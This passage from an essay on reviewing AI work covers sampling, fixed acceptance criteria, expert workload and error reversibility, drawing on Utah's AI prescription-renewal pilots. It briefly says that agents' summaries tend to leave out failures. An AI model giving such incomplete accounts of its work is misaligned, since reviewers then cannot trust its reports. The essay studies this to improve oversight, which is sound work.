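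Reviewers should still look at suspicious cases, but they should count them separately. In the third stage of Nolla's pilot, physicians review the 10% sample plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. These extra cases will probably contain more flaws, so adding them to the sample would make the flaw rate look too high.

A clean sample is evidence only about the system and the kind of task it came from. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians found it too cautious. That might be an improvement, but the tuned system could also approve some renewals that the old one rightly stopped, and the 91% agreement rate applies only to the old system.

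New tasks cause the same problem. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser hopes to treat patients from age 13, and the company is exploring birth control prescriptions. Results from adults with acne would be weak evidence about either use. Some changes to a model are trivial, but a reviewer often can't tell which, so it is safest to draw a new sample after every change. Reviewing 59 outputs at ten minutes each takes almost ten hours.

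### Making the signature mean more

A signer can read the work before the agent's summary. This may help because summaries tend to leave out failures, and incomplete comments made programmers more confident without making them more accurate. But a good summary shows a reader where to start, so reading the work without one takes longer. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether reading order changes how many faults people catch in an agent's work. Li's experiment gives some reason to doubt that it does, since AI judges that could see the code weren't swayed by the agent's closing message.

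For a prescription, the equivalent would be for the physician to choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. Agreement would then be much better evidence that the AI was right. But the AI would save the physician no work, so this makes most sense for a random sample of prescriptions.

Organisations can also fix their acceptance criteria in advance, so that nobody lowers the standard after seeing a polished result. The criteria have to be precise. If two physicians review each prescription, for example, "95% agreement" could mean that both agree with the AI 95% of the time or that at least one does. If each physician agrees with 95% of prescriptions, independently of the other, both agree with about 90% and at least one agrees with 99.75%. Real physicians would probably object to many of the same prescriptions, which would narrow the gap.

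Writing good criteria takes expert time. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot that gives teaching advice (*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, 2026). Teaching experts helped write the evaluation criteria, but they struggled because they knew little about AI. The study covered only one small team and didn't test whether setting criteria in advance leads to better approvals.

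Another choice is how closely to review each kind of work. Suppose that 2% of outputs are flawed, and that an expert spends ten minutes on each output and catches 80% of the flaws. Checking 1,000 outputs would take 167 hours and catch 16 flaws, or more than ten hours for each flaw caught. That time is well spent if a flaw could put someone in hospital, but if someone could fix the flaw later in an hour, it would be better to inspect only a sample.

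Utah's pilots and Article 14 both match oversight to risk. This principle is easy to defend, but nobody has shown that Utah's stages are the right ones. To apply it, an organisation also has to know how harmful an error would be before anyone has inspected the work. An agent's change to a single setting can look trivial but take down a whole service.

Finally, organisations can log corrections made after sign-off, along with who approved the work and what that person had seen. Only this habit would eventually show whether the others help. Doctronic must log every decision point in its system and tell the state about complaints and harm. Such records take staff time, raise privacy problems and contain only the faults that somebody noticed. They should also cover some rejected work, to show whether reviewers are too strict.

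### When experts can't keep up

Experts can't inspect everything that agents produce. An expert who reviews for six hours a day and spends ten minutes on each output can get through 36 a day. If an agent produced 1,000 a day, the organisation would need 28 such experts. They would also get tired. The experts in the study by Szymanski and colleagues complained of fatigue from repetitive tasks, and the team turned to a mix of experts, developers and AI judges.

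Requiring an expert to sign off on everything can also do harm. Stanford HAI's *Utah's Experiment with AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* describes patients who struggle to see a physician, and physicians who renew prescriptions by email without pay. If every renewal has to wait for one of those physicians, some patients will go without their medicine.

People can sometimes check the result easily without reading the work itself. In *Noland*, someone could have looked up all 23 quotations without following the legal argument. Acne is also fairly easy to follow up. Nolla's patients have weekly check-ins, and those who aren't getting better go to a clinician. Software teams can run a program on real inputs, and in mathematics a proof checker can replace almost all of the reading.

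This works best when errors show up soon and are easy to reverse. If an acne cream irritates someone's skin, they can stop using it. A patient whose blood pressure medicine is no longer working may feel fine for years, so a reviewer would learn very little from a lack of complaints. For that renewal, someone has to check whether the AI asked for a recent blood pressure reading, and what the reading was.
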